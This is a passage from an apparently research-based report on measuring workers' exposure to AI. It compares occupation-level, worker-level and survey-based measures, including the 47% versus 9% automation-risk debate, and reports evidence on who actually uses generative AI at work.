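hours = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the chance that AI gets a step right. The saving comes from t, which the worker spends once per attempt however many steps the chain has.

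For this account, let exposure be AI's chance of success. The split job then has two steps at which AI succeeds 70% of the time and two at which it succeeds 30% of the time, a slightly milder version of fully exposed and unexposed. In the even job, AI succeeds 50% of the time at every step. The average is 0.5 in both. Suppose each step takes ten hours by hand and 7.5 hours to instruct and check. The cheapest arrangements, following an example by Demirer and colleagues with adapted numbers, are:

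| Job | AI's success rate at each step, in order | Cheapest arrangement | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | A person does everything | 40 |
| Split, exposed steps apart | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | A person does everything | 40 |
| Split, exposed steps together | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | AI does the first two steps, and a person checks the second | 35.3 |

A single exposed step isn't worth giving to AI, because it would take 7.5 / 0.7, or about 10.7 hours, compared with 10 by hand. Two neighbouring exposed steps are, because together they would take 7.5 / (0.7 × 0.7), or about 15.3 hours, compared with 20 by hand. The two versions of the split job contain identical steps, so they have the same mean and concentration, and only the order of the steps determines whether the employer uses AI.

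Small improvements in AI may also have no effect for a while and then change a lot at once. If AI's success rate in the even job rose from 0.5 to 0.6 at every step, a person would still do everything. Just above 0.61, the employer's cheapest arrangement is to have AI do all four steps in two chains of two. Demirer and colleagues call such points reorganisation thresholds, and an exposure score that rises smoothly with AI's abilities does not show where they are.

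AI may even end up doing steps that people do better. In another of their examples, AI is 95% reliable at a first step that takes a person 25 hours, only 30% reliable at a second that takes a person six hours, and can easily do a third. If the employer assigned each step separately to whoever could do it in less time, the person would keep the first two and the job would take 35.4 hours. Giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 hours, because the worker checks only the end result. A rater judging the second step by itself would call it unexposed.

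To look for chains in practice, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 human exposure ratings with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they took it from a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had put in order for the American Productivity & Quality Center, and from a language model's ordering of each occupation's O*NET tasks.

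In both sources, the steps AI performed were consecutive far more often than would be expected by chance. AI was more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. Chains would produce all three patterns, but other features of a workflow, such as keeping all the work in digital files, could also contribute. The data also cover AI use, not employment, so they do not show that clustered exposure leads to more job losses.

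### What the remaining work requires

In the split job, it also matters which two tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from the fact that each worker in an occupation must be able to do every task that AI or other software hasn't taken over. Workers with more expertise can do the easier tasks, but workers with less cannot do the harder ones.

Suppose two of the split job's tasks require a professional qualification and the other two don't. If AI takes over the two that don't, only qualified people can do the rest, and because there are fewer of them, pay rises and employment falls. If AI instead takes over the tasks that require the qualification, almost anyone can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises. The mean is 0.5 and the concentration is 0.25 in both cases. In the even job, AI takes over half of every task but the worker still needs every skill,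 so there is little reason under the model to expect either change.

Computers changed two clerical occupations in opposite ways after 1980. Software took over routine bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with more problem-solving. The number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. For inventory clerks, software took over some of the more skilled work, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

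Autor and Thompson then checked whether the pattern held across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They used the wording of each description to measure how much expertise the task required, assuming that specialist work is described with rare words that mostly occur in one field. Occupations that became more expert tended to have rising pay and falling employment, while those that became less expert tended to have falling pay and rising employment.

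The number of tasks had a separate effect. Employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. An exposure score resembles a count of the tasks an occupation might lose, so it may help to predict employment but be of little use for predicting pay. Autor and Thompson accept another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that employers may have had all the bookkeeping they needed once it became cheaper. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

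### When cheaper work creates more of it

How strongly customers respond to lower prices can decide whether AI costs jobs at all. Suppose AI halves the hours needed for each unit of output, as in the additive account. If labour is the only cost, AI is free and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price also halves. The hours the firm needs then change by

new hours / old hours = c¹⁻ᵋ

where c is the new labour time per unit as a fraction of the old, here 0.5, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 41% and the firm needs 71% of the hours it needed before. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and the hours stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, sales quadruple and the firm needs twice the hours. All three cases fit an exposure score of 0.5.

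Pushan Dutt's *How to AI?* describes how demand affected the employment of bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and total teller employment rose for about 25 years. Mobile banking later reduced the need for branches. Someone who scored tellers' tasks in 1980 would have needed to foresee both the growth in branches and their later decline to predict teller employment correctly.

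The firm-growth term in the model by Hampole and colleagues also captures demand. A one standard deviation increase in a firm's use of AI raised its revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points. Firms may have taken some of that growth from competitors, in which case it would not have raised overall employment.

The growth of AI-using firms offset much of the direct loss in exposed occupations. Business and financial occupations still declined by 2.2% over five years relative to the average. Food preparation and serving declined by 4.6% because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. AI hardly affected the tasks in these jobs, so a ranking by exposure would have placed them among the safest.

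Cost matters as well as demand. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who rated how feasible it is to train AI on each task, point out that a firm gains only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of building the training environment. Workers in small or low-paid occupations may therefore keep doing tasks that AI could learn.

### What a measure needs besides the average

Researchers can calculate the spread of exposure from task scores they already have. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) applies the variance used by Hampole and colleagues to public sector roles and current AI systems. The variance can mislead when it is calculated from the 2023 ratings, because the beta version gives a score of 0.5 to any task that needs extra software. An occupation consisting entirely of such tasks has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0, like the even job, but AI doesn't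 do half of each task. All the tasks are unexposed until someone builds the software and fully exposed afterwards.

Recording the order of tasks takes new data. Demirer and colleagues used a business-process catalogue that covers only operational work, and relied on a language model to order the tasks in all other work. They found that the model's orderings agreed substantially with the catalogue and with logs that companies' software recorded as the work happened. The model is therefore a usable substitute, but this method still assigns the same sequence to every worker in an occupation.

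A measure also needs to record how many tasks AI leaves for people, what expertise those tasks require, and whether workers can use the freed time to do them better. Gans would add records of how workers spend their time before and after adoption, the quality of the remaining work, and job adverts that reveal new specialist roles. The adverts matter because firms may change which tasks each job includes. If AI starts reading scans, a hospital could have radiologists both consult with patients and oversee the AI, or it could split those duties between two people.

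Concentrated exposure protects workers only if the same person does both exposed and unexposed tasks. If the staff of the split job specialise, those who do only the two exposed tasks have no unexposed tasks to move to, even though the occupation's mean and variance of exposure stay the same.

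## Measuring the tasks of individual workers

To find out whether colleagues specialise, some researchers survey people about what they do at work and score each worker separately. The best-known example estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with 47% in an earlier estimate that scored whole occupations. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and cover only what machines could technically do. Scoring workers instead of occupations probably explains only part of the difference.

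### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne, who scored whole occupations, first published the 47% figure in 2013. At a workshop in Oxford, they showed machine-learning experts the O*NET task descriptions of various occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They kept the answers for the 70 occupations the experts were most confident about. Their classifier then used nine O*NET measures of abilities that engineers found hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, to predict a probability of automation for another 632 occupations. They called any probability above 0.7 high risk, and the occupations above that threshold employed 47% of US workers.

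Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that this method gives everyone in an occupation the same tasks. David Autor and Michael Handel had shown in 2013 that tasks differ a great deal within occupations. Arntz and colleagues therefore used PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which people report how often they do things such as selling, negotiating or reading manuals at work.

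They converted these answers into shares of working time. A daily task counted as 1, a task done less than daily but more than once a week as 1/2, and rarer tasks as 1/7 or 1/30. They then divided each number by the worker's total. Someone who makes sales and fills in forms every day, trains colleagues twice a week and reports no other tasks would have shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. A daily task counts the same however long it takes, as with O*NET's frequency ratings.

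Next, Arntz and colleagues estimated how each reported task, along with characteristics such as education and income, related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities among US workers. The survey gave only broad occupation codes, each covering several of Frey and Osborne's occupations, so they assigned each worker all the probabilities that might apply. They fitted the model, gave more weight to the probabilities closest to its predictions, and repeated these two steps until the weights settled. They then applied the model to workers in 21 countries.

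On average across countries, 9% of jobs had an automation risk of at least 70%, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany. In the US, the share was also 9% and the mean risk was 38%. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100%, whereas most of the new estimates were in between. Arntz and colleagues attributed the difference to hard-to-automate tasks within high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne had scored bookkeeping clerks at 98% and retail salespeople at 92%, but in a separate US survey only 24% of clerks and 4% of salespeople did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

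Two OECD researchers, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, later estimated that 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk of automation, and that a further 32% had a risk of between 50% and 70%. *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (Quintini, 2019) describes their method. They used PIAAC's Canadian sample, which has detailed occupation codes, to find people in the occupations that the Oxford experts had labelled. They then fitted a model using survey questions close to Frey and Osborne's hard-to-automate abilities, and used it to predict the risk for workers in other countries.

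Both studies scored individual workers from the same survey, but their estimates for some countries differ widely. Arntz and colleagues put 11% of Slovak jobs and 10% of Norwegian jobs at high risk, while Nedelkoska and Quintini put 33% and 6% at high risk. Since the unit of analysis was the same, these differences must come from the model, the choice of questions or the occupation codes.

### What a cut-off does

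Some of the change from occupation to worker scores is simple arithmetic. Suppose the risks of an occupation's workers spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. The share of them above a cut-off of 0.7 is then

share above 0.7 = (highest − 0.7) / (highest − lowest)

For two invented occupations, this gives:

| Occupation | Mean risk | Range of workers' risks | Share above 0.7, everyone given the mean | Share above 0.7, each worker scored |
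|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.92 | 100% | 55% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0% | 25% |

If A and B employ the same number of people, the share at high risk falls from 50% to 40% when the researcher scores each worker. If B employs three times as many people as A, the share rises from 25% to 32.5%. Scoring individuals can therefore raise or lower the figure, depending on how many people work in occupations just above the cut-off and how many in occupations just below it.

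Few workers fall on the other side of the 0.7 cut-off when their occupation's score is far from it. Frey and Osborne scored bookkeeping clerks at 0.98. No clerk's risk can exceed 1, so if the clerks' risks average 0.98, at most about 7% of them can be at or below 0.7. (If a share p were at exactly 0.7 and everyone else at 1, the average would be 1 − 0.3p, which equals 0.98 when p is 0.067.) For retail salespeople, scored at 0.92, the limit is about 27%.

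Arntz and colleagues therefore cannot have got from 47% to 9% just by letting workers vary around Frey and Osborne's scores. Their model must also have lowered the average risk of many occupations. The evidence on face-to-face contact supports this. If 96% of retail salespeople work in groups or deal with people in person, that is a reason to think Frey and Osborne's score of 0.92 was too high for the whole occupation, but we learn little from it about how much salespeople differ from one another.

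### Objections to the lower figures

Osborne and Frey (2018) reply to both estimates in *Automation and the future of work*. They doubt that tasks vary much within an occupation, since a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. They add that employers could simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers' tasks in 1900 differed with the soil and the weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

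They also asked the OECD to publish how risk is distributed among the workers in each occupation. Frey repeated the complaint two years later in the New Statesman (2020), saying "They don't show a single plot or figure on that". The request was reasonable, because the distribution would show directly whether truck drivers, for example, fall on both sides of the cut-off.

Another objection is that the model used by Arntz and colleagues includes personal characteristics. Osborne and Frey argue that it would make a female taxi driver with a PhD appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The published coefficients suggest that sex hardly matters. If the model has the usual logistic form and a man has a risk of 50%, a woman with otherwise identical answers would have a risk of about 49%. Education matters much more. Moving from the lowest of three education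 levels to the highest would cut a 50% risk to about 38%, roughly as much as spending ten percentage points more of one's working time influencing people.

One argument for including education is that it stands in for difficult tasks the survey does not ask about. But it also makes an overqualified cashier look safer than a less educated cashier doing the same work. Osborne and Frey suggest that Nedelkoska and Quintini may have got a higher figure because they left out demographic variables.

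A deeper problem is that nobody has labelled individual workers as automatable or not. All these studies label occupations instead, so a model can learn only how the tasks of people in high-risk occupations differ from those of people in low-risk ones. Using it to estimate an individual's risk means assuming that a bookkeeper who reports a counsellor's tasks is about as safe from automation as a counsellor.

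This also pulls the predictions towards the middle. Suppose two occupations of equal size have labels of 0.95 and 0.05, and the survey asks only whether people regularly advise clients. In the high-risk occupation 35% say yes, and in the low-risk one 65% do. Of all the people who say no, 65% are then in the high-risk occupation, so the best prediction for them is

0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.635

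For people who say yes, the predicted score is 0.365. Half the workforce had a label above 0.7, but nobody has a predicted score above 0.7. The whole change comes from using a question that separates the two occupations poorly. Better questions would move the predictions back towards 0.95 and 0.05, and if the answers identified each person's occupation perfectly, everyone's score would equal their occupation's label.

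Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They asked 35 experts, from Austrian companies and from machine learning, whether within ten years algorithms or robots would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks of Austria's 100 most common occupations. They then linked the answers to PIAAC workers in two models. One used yes-or-no labels, and only for occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. The other used the experts' average answer, so an even split counted as 0.5.

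Both models used workers' own answers about their tasks. The yes-or-no model still gave a distribution of risk with two peaks and a large high-risk group, as Frey and Osborne had found. The model based on averages gave a single peak in the middle, with few people at high risk, as Arntz and colleagues had found. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed. Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the gap between the published estimates comes mainly from the choice of model and much less from differences in tasks within occupations.

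Their experiment shows that the model alone can produce a gap of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how much the unit of analysis contributes, because they did not also run each model on occupation averages. The yes-or-no labels can't be the whole explanation either, because Nedelkoska and Quintini also started from the Oxford experts' labels and arrived at 14%. Leaving out contested occupations probably matters too, because Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on occupations the experts felt sure about, and its predictions may be too confident for the ones in between.

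Osborne and Frey argue that their model is better because it is more accurate on occupations held back from training. Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, so it depends only on the ranking. Moving all of Frey and Osborne's probabilities closer to 0.5 while keeping them in order would leave the AUC unchanged, but could reduce the share of jobs above 0.7 from 47% to almost nothing. A higher AUC is therefore a good reason to prefer their ranking of occupations, but it can't show whether the right share is 47%, 14% or 9%.

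### A British index for generative AI

The rankings have since changed with the technology. *Nine Raters, One Index*, by Henseke and colleagues, scores British workers for exposure to generative AI, and its ranking has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's. Frey and Osborne, like Arntz and colleagues, found the highest risk among people with low pay and little education, whereas exposure in the British index is highest in professional work and lowest in manual jobs.

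The index uses the Skills and Employment Surveys, which have interviewed representative samples of British workers about every five years since the mid-1980s. Respondents rate up to 44 activities, such as writing long documents or persuading people, on a five-point scale from "essential" to "not at all important". The researchers turn these answers into weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Language models rate the exposure of each activity separately for 25 broad occupation groups, because "selling" involves different work for a software developer and a plumber. A worker's exposure is then

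exposure = (I₁p₁ + I₂p₂ + … + I₄₄p₄₄) / (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₄₄)

where I is the weight the worker gives an activity and p is that activity's exposure in the worker's occupation group.

Two hypothetical colleagues rate the importance of writing (exposure 0.6), persuading (0.3) and lifting (0) in their work. The first rates writing essential, persuading fairly important and lifting not at all important, so their exposure is (0.6 + 0.15) / 1.5 = 0.5. The second rates persuading essential and both writing and lifting fairly important, so their exposure is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

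Henseke and colleagues compared groups of workers by sex, age, ethnicity and education. In an earlier version of the index, which relied on one model's ratings, graduates scored about ten percentage points higher than people whose highest qualification was GCSEs (exams taken at 16) or the equivalent. Women scored about two points higher than men. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation removed at least 86% of each statistically significant gap, so graduates are more exposed almost entirely because they work in more exposed occupations.

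People in the same occupation can still differ widely in their exposure. If half the accountants in a country scored 0.3 and half scored 0.6, with equal numbers of men and women in each half, occupation would still explain the whole gap between men and women. An occupation score will usually be good enough for comparing groups, but it offers little help to an adviser trying to work out which accountants are exposed.

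Part of the result also comes from how the researchers built the index. Because the language models rated every activity separately for each occupation group, two people with identical survey answers get different scores if they belong to different groups. This raises the share of the differences in workers' scores that occupation explains.

Applying the same method to PIAAC gives a more direct estimate of the variation among colleagues. Among 84,560 workers in 22 countries, broad groups based on occupation and industry accounted for 70% of the variation in exposure rank, after the researchers adjusted for country, sex, age, education, literacy and numeracy. The remaining 30% was among people in the same group. Some of that probably reflects differences between detailed occupations, because the groups are broad, and some must be error in how people answered. Occupation therefore captures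 most of the variation in this kind of index, though the 70% figure depends on using ratings that already differ by occupation.

Between 2017 and 2023–24, the average British worker moved up 4.5 percentile points in the ranking of AI exposure. Growth in more exposed occupations accounted for 99.6% of the rise. Within occupations, the mix of activities people reported was no more exposed than before.

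Occupation is a much weaker guide to exposure in comparisons between countries. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) extends Felten's ability-based score to individual workers, using PIAAC, similar surveys and statistical predictions for 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment. Workers in low-income countries score roughly 0.8 US standard deviations below those in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. But when Quintini compared automation risk in other countries with that in Canada, differences within occupations mattered about as much as differences in which occupations people had.

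### Advertised roles in the British civil service

Job adverts describe what a particular post involves in more detail than surveys do. For *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues collected 283,484 civil service vacancies published between 2018 and 2026, covering 748,690 roles in 83 departments. They extracted 2.7 million tasks, nearly ten per vacancy, and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. They combined the eight estimates and weighted the vacancies to match the existing workforce by department, grade and profession.

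Differences among tasks within a role accounted for 65.3% of the variance in exposure. A civil servant's profession and grade together explained 4.0%. By subtraction, differences between roles with the same profession and grade accounted for about 31%.

The 65.3% of variance that lies within roles is not evidence that colleagues differ, because one worker's tasks can differ in exposure. Suppose everyone in an occupation had the "split" job from the previous section, with two fully exposed tasks and two unexposed ones. All of the variance would be within the job, and every worker would have the same exposure, 0.5.

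The models' errors also add to the 65.3%. If a model rates one task too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel out in the role's average but remain in the differences between its tasks. Using eight models reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The 31% is more relevant to whether an average can represent individual posts. It suggests that a single score for, say, all middle-ranking policy officials would misjudge many of their roles. But civil service professions are very broad, and Operational Delivery alone covers 53% of the advertised roles. Much of the 31% might therefore disappear if the researchers compared people in the same detailed occupation. Some of it may also come from differences in how managers write adverts.

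Even counting roles does not measure individual workers, because everyone hired through the same advert gets the same score. The 4% of vacancies that advertise ten or more roles account for almost half of all roles, many of them from national campaigns to recruit prison officers or Border Force officers. An advert also describes the work the employer expected when it was published, and the person hired may soon be doing something else.

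### What skills surveys miss

Surveys of workers cover only part of their work. Henseke and colleagues estimate that the 44 activities in the British surveys account for about a third of working time, and those covered by PIAAC's questions for 38%. They left the rest out of their scores, which amounts to assuming that it is as exposed as the part the surveys cover. When they instead treated the rest as unexposed, the index became worse at distinguishing people who use AI at work from those who don't. Its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

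Samples are also small once researchers divide them by occupation. The 2023–24 British survey has about 5,800 respondents, and some occupations have fewer than 40. If 20 out of 40 people in an occupation call an activity essential, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. For an earlier version of their vacancy analysis, Henseke and colleagues had to use scores from broader groups for 14% of detailed occupations, because each had fewer than ten respondents. Stephany and Lorenz could fit their yes-or-no model to only 507 people, all German, because the Austrian data lacked detailed occupation codes. They then used the model to predict the risk for 4,438 people, nearly half of them in Austria.

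Arntz and colleagues argue that workers can describe their actual tasks better than an official description of their occupation can. But nobody checks the workers' answers, and respondents may use the scale differently. One nurse may call writing essential because patients would suffer without accurate notes, while a colleague who writes just as many notes calls it fairly important because it takes only half an hour a day. The British index would give them different scores for the same work. O*NET averages out such differences across many respondents, but they remain in an individual's score.

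The questions are also old. The British surveys have covered a consistent set of activities since 1997, so researchers can compare workers over nearly three decades. PIAAC includes questions about how often people use a word processor or a spreadsheet. Neither covers giving instructions to an AI system or checking its output. A policy adviser who wrote every report without AI in 2017 and spent 2024 correcting a chatbot's drafts could truthfully call writing long documents essential in both years, and the survey would show no change in the job.

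## Asking workers whether they use AI

Task ratings and skills surveys do not show whether people use AI, so some researchers ask workers directly. The most detailed answers come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which the economists Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin have run online since 2020 with American adults aged 18 to 64. Researchers can also use the RPS to check exposure scores. If the scores identify the work that AI can help with, people in high-scoring occupations should report using AI more.

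### Ten activities per worker

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four waves of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, in which nearly 14,000 workers reported which of their tasks they do with AI. Each worker typed in a job title, and software suggested matches from a list of more than 40,000. If none fitted, a program proposed five occupations based on the title and the industry. The researchers dropped the workers who rejected all five, about 4% of the total.

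The worker then saw the ten detailed work activities that rank as most important for that occupation in O*NET, and selected the ones they personally perform. Those who had answered yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" also marked the activities for which they regularly use it. The answers give two adoption rates:

occupation rate = workers in the occupation who use AI / all workers in the occupation

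task rate = workers who use AI for the task / all workers who perform the task

O*NET has too many detailed activities to show them all to each worker, so the survey lists only ten. Workers selected 4.7 of their ten on average. The resulting mix of activities has a correlation of 0.88 with one that the researchers built from official employment figures and O*NET's full lists, so the shorter list does not greatly distort the picture of the whole economy. It can still miss some uses of AI. If a nurse uses AI only to draft the shift rota, and that activity is not among the ten, the nurse's answers raise the rate of AI use for the occupation but not for any task. The answers also don't show how much time each activity takes.

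The respondents belong to a commercial panel whose members join online and earn a small payment for each survey. Bick and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey on characteristics such as age, education and occupation. Before weighting, computing, mathematics and statistics was the most over-represented degree subject among graduates, and people with those degrees probably use AI more than most. The resulting error is unlikely to be large, because the RPS finds a similar rate of ChatGPT use to other surveys, including one that sampled people by postal address.

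### Many occupations, few near-universal uses

The share of employed adults who use generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of workers using AI, but only about 40% of tasks reach that level. Adoption by occupation ranges from 5% for animal caretakers to 87% for computer and information research scientists.

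Fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate of reported AI use above 50%. The highest is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients.

An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its tasks because colleagues use AI for different things. Suppose ten programmers all write both code and documentation. If six use AI only for code and the other four only for documentation, the occupation rate is 100%, but the task rates are 60% for code and 40% for documentation. The occupation rate can therefore be high while AI assists only a small part of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults in the same survey had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all working hours, according to the FRED Blog.

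### How well exposure scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared the occupation rates with six exposure scores. They also compared the three scores by Eloundou and colleagues with task rates, using O*NET's 332 intermediate activities.

| Exposure score | R² across occupations | R² across activities |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (chatbot alone) | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Beta (half weight for tasks needing extra software) | 0.402 | 0.338 |
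| Zeta (full weight for those tasks) | 0.496 | 0.439 |
| Felten and colleagues (abilities) | 0.529 | not available |
| Webb (patents) | 0.228 | not available |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018 (machine learning) | 0.006 | not available |

Alpha hardly predicts use. People and GPT-4 agreed least on the ratings behind it, and many of the AI products people now use include the extra software alpha leaves out.

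The best predictor of AI use is Felten's score, which predates ChatGPT and involves no judgement about language models. This fits Rai's argument that exposure scores largely capture how much cognitive work an occupation involves. An R² of 0.53 may therefore reflect little more than office workers using AI more than manual workers do, and it is weak evidence that anyone has correctly judged AI's abilities task by task.

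Researchers elsewhere have also found higher adoption in more exposed occupations. In Korea, 52% of workers use generative AI for work, and adoption is higher in occupations that score higher on a Felten-style index, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used AI at work. When Henseke divided the workers into fifths by their occupations' scores on a version of the British index, adoption rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth to nearly 25% in the most exposed.

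Some of that rise comes from other factors associated with exposure. Comparing people of the same age and sex in the same country, Henseke found that workers whose occupation was one standard deviation more exposed were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to 4.9 points after Henseke also accounted for education, computer use, workplace and industry.

### Predicting which workers use AI

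Exposure scores do much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. In the RPS, a worker's detailed occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in AI use among workers, which is the most any occupation-level score could explain. The zeta score explains 8.1%, slightly less than half of that.

Low R² values among workers are partly unavoidable when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose two occupations of equal size have adoption rates of 30% and 60%. A score that ranks them correctly has an R² of 1 across occupations. Among workers, average adoption is 45%, so the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The variance between the occupations is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the same score has an R² of about 0.09 among workers.

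The score in this example is still useful, because people in the second occupation are twice as likely to use AI, but it predicts individual use poorly. Guessing that everyone in the second occupation uses AI and nobody in the first does would be wrong for 35% of people, compared with 45% for guessing that nobody uses AI.

Bick and colleagues then examined how much AI use depends on the task and how much on the person. For each of 55,634 pairs of a worker and a task the worker performs, they recorded whether the worker used AI for that task. Fixed effects for tasks explained 11% of the variation. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to 13%. Replacing those four characteristics with a fixed effect for each person raised it to 44%.

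A person's fixed effect includes their occupation, their employer's rules and the software available to them, as well as their skills and habits. Much of the 44% probably also comes from the difference between users and non-users, since non-users answer "no" for every task. If 45% of workers used AI, and each applied it to a random half of their tasks, knowing the person would explain about 35% of the variation even though all the users were alike. Whether someone uses AI at all therefore seems to matter more than how widely users apply it.

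### Gains, costs and experience

Bick and colleagues explain these differences with a simple model, in which a worker uses AI for a task if

gain ≥ task cost + personal cost + remaining cost

The gain is the increase in output per hour. The task cost is the same for everyone who does the task, and is high when, for example, the work involves confidential data. The personal cost depends on the worker's skills, beliefs and experience, and applies to all their tasks. The remaining cost covers quirks, such as a worker finding AI easy to use for coding but awkward for brainstorming.

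Suppose AI would double the speed at which two paralegals summarise contracts, a gain of 1.0. The task cost is 0.6 because the contracts are confidential. One paralegal has a personal cost of 0.2 and the other 0.5, and neither has any remaining cost. The first uses AI because her total cost of 0.8 is less than the gain, and the second does not because her total cost of 1.1 is more. An exposure score depends only on the predicted gain, so the task has the same score for both.

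In the model, experience with AI reduces the personal cost of using it. If so, people who learn to use AI for one task should find it easier to use for others. The researchers tested this in three ways.

Among people who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier now use it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation, demographics and the number of tasks performed. But enthusiasts tend to start early and might have used AI widely anyway.

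To separate learning from enthusiasm, the researchers predicted each worker's use of AI from other people's. For a given task, they calculated how often everyone else uses AI for the worker's other tasks. A 10-point rise in the predicted share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using AI for the given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. The method assumes that people who are keen on AI don't tend to choose jobs with many tasks that suit it, which is doubtful when the comparison covers different occupations. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Workers in the same occupation have task lists too similar for this comparison to show whether learning has an effect.

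The same method suggests that using AI at work makes someone about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work. This comparison is also between people in the same broad group of occupations, so a data analyst may use AI at home because of the same interests that led to the job. All three results are consistent with learning, but they could also come from differences in who takes which job. If learning matters, adoption will keep spreading within occupations while their exposure scores stay the same.

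### Receptionists and medical secretaries

To find the occupations that fit the scores worst, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line relating adoption to the zeta score, then compared each occupation's actual rate with the rate on the line.

| Occupation | Actual adoption (%) | Predicted from zeta (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | 54.0 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8 | 61.0 |
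| Tellers | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 | 38.6 |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7 | 19.5 |

Many of the occupations whose workers use much less AI than predicted are clerical, including customer service representatives. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to adopt AI, and that standardised procedures, compliance rules and confidential records may stand in the way. Workers who use more AI than predicted often have more freedom to decide how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. Henseke's European results give some support to the explanation about freedom, because exposure was associated with a larger rise in adoption among employees who had more say in workplace decisions, even within the same occupation.

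Small samples could explain some of the surprises. The researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate of 50% among 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points. Such occupations will tend to appear among the largest gaps. Online panels may also attract construction equipment operators who are unusually comfortable with computers. But chance can't explain the low rate among receptionists, because if their true rate were 54%, even a sample of only 20 would almost never produce a rate as low as 7.6%.

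The zeta score may be wrong about reception work, much of which is dealing with visitors in person. Alternatively, the clinic or hotel may use an automated phone system that answers calls without the receptionist. The receptionist would then truthfully report not using AI, and the survey would show low adoption in an occupation where AI had taken over part of the work.

### Comparative advantage in Germany

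An employer might also leave a capable AI system unused because a person does the task more cheaply. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relationship between exposure scores and the AI use that German employees reported in a representative survey. They then built a measure of adoption that compares AI's productivity and the cost of using it with the worker's productivity and wage.

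Suppose two clerks each earn €24 an hour. One writes eight letters an hour, at €3 each, and the other writes four, at €6 each. If a letter written with AI costs €4, including the time spent checking it, AI saves money only on the second clerk's letters, even though both clerks have the same exposure score.

Across German occupations, Lindenlaub and colleagues' index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use, compared with 14% for a model based on exposure alone. The two approaches differ substantially for about 30% of workers. Some of the improvement is expected, because the researchers inferred the cost of using AI for each task from observed adoption. A stricter test would be to predict adoption in a later year or another country. The result still supports the view that wages and costs affect who uses AI.

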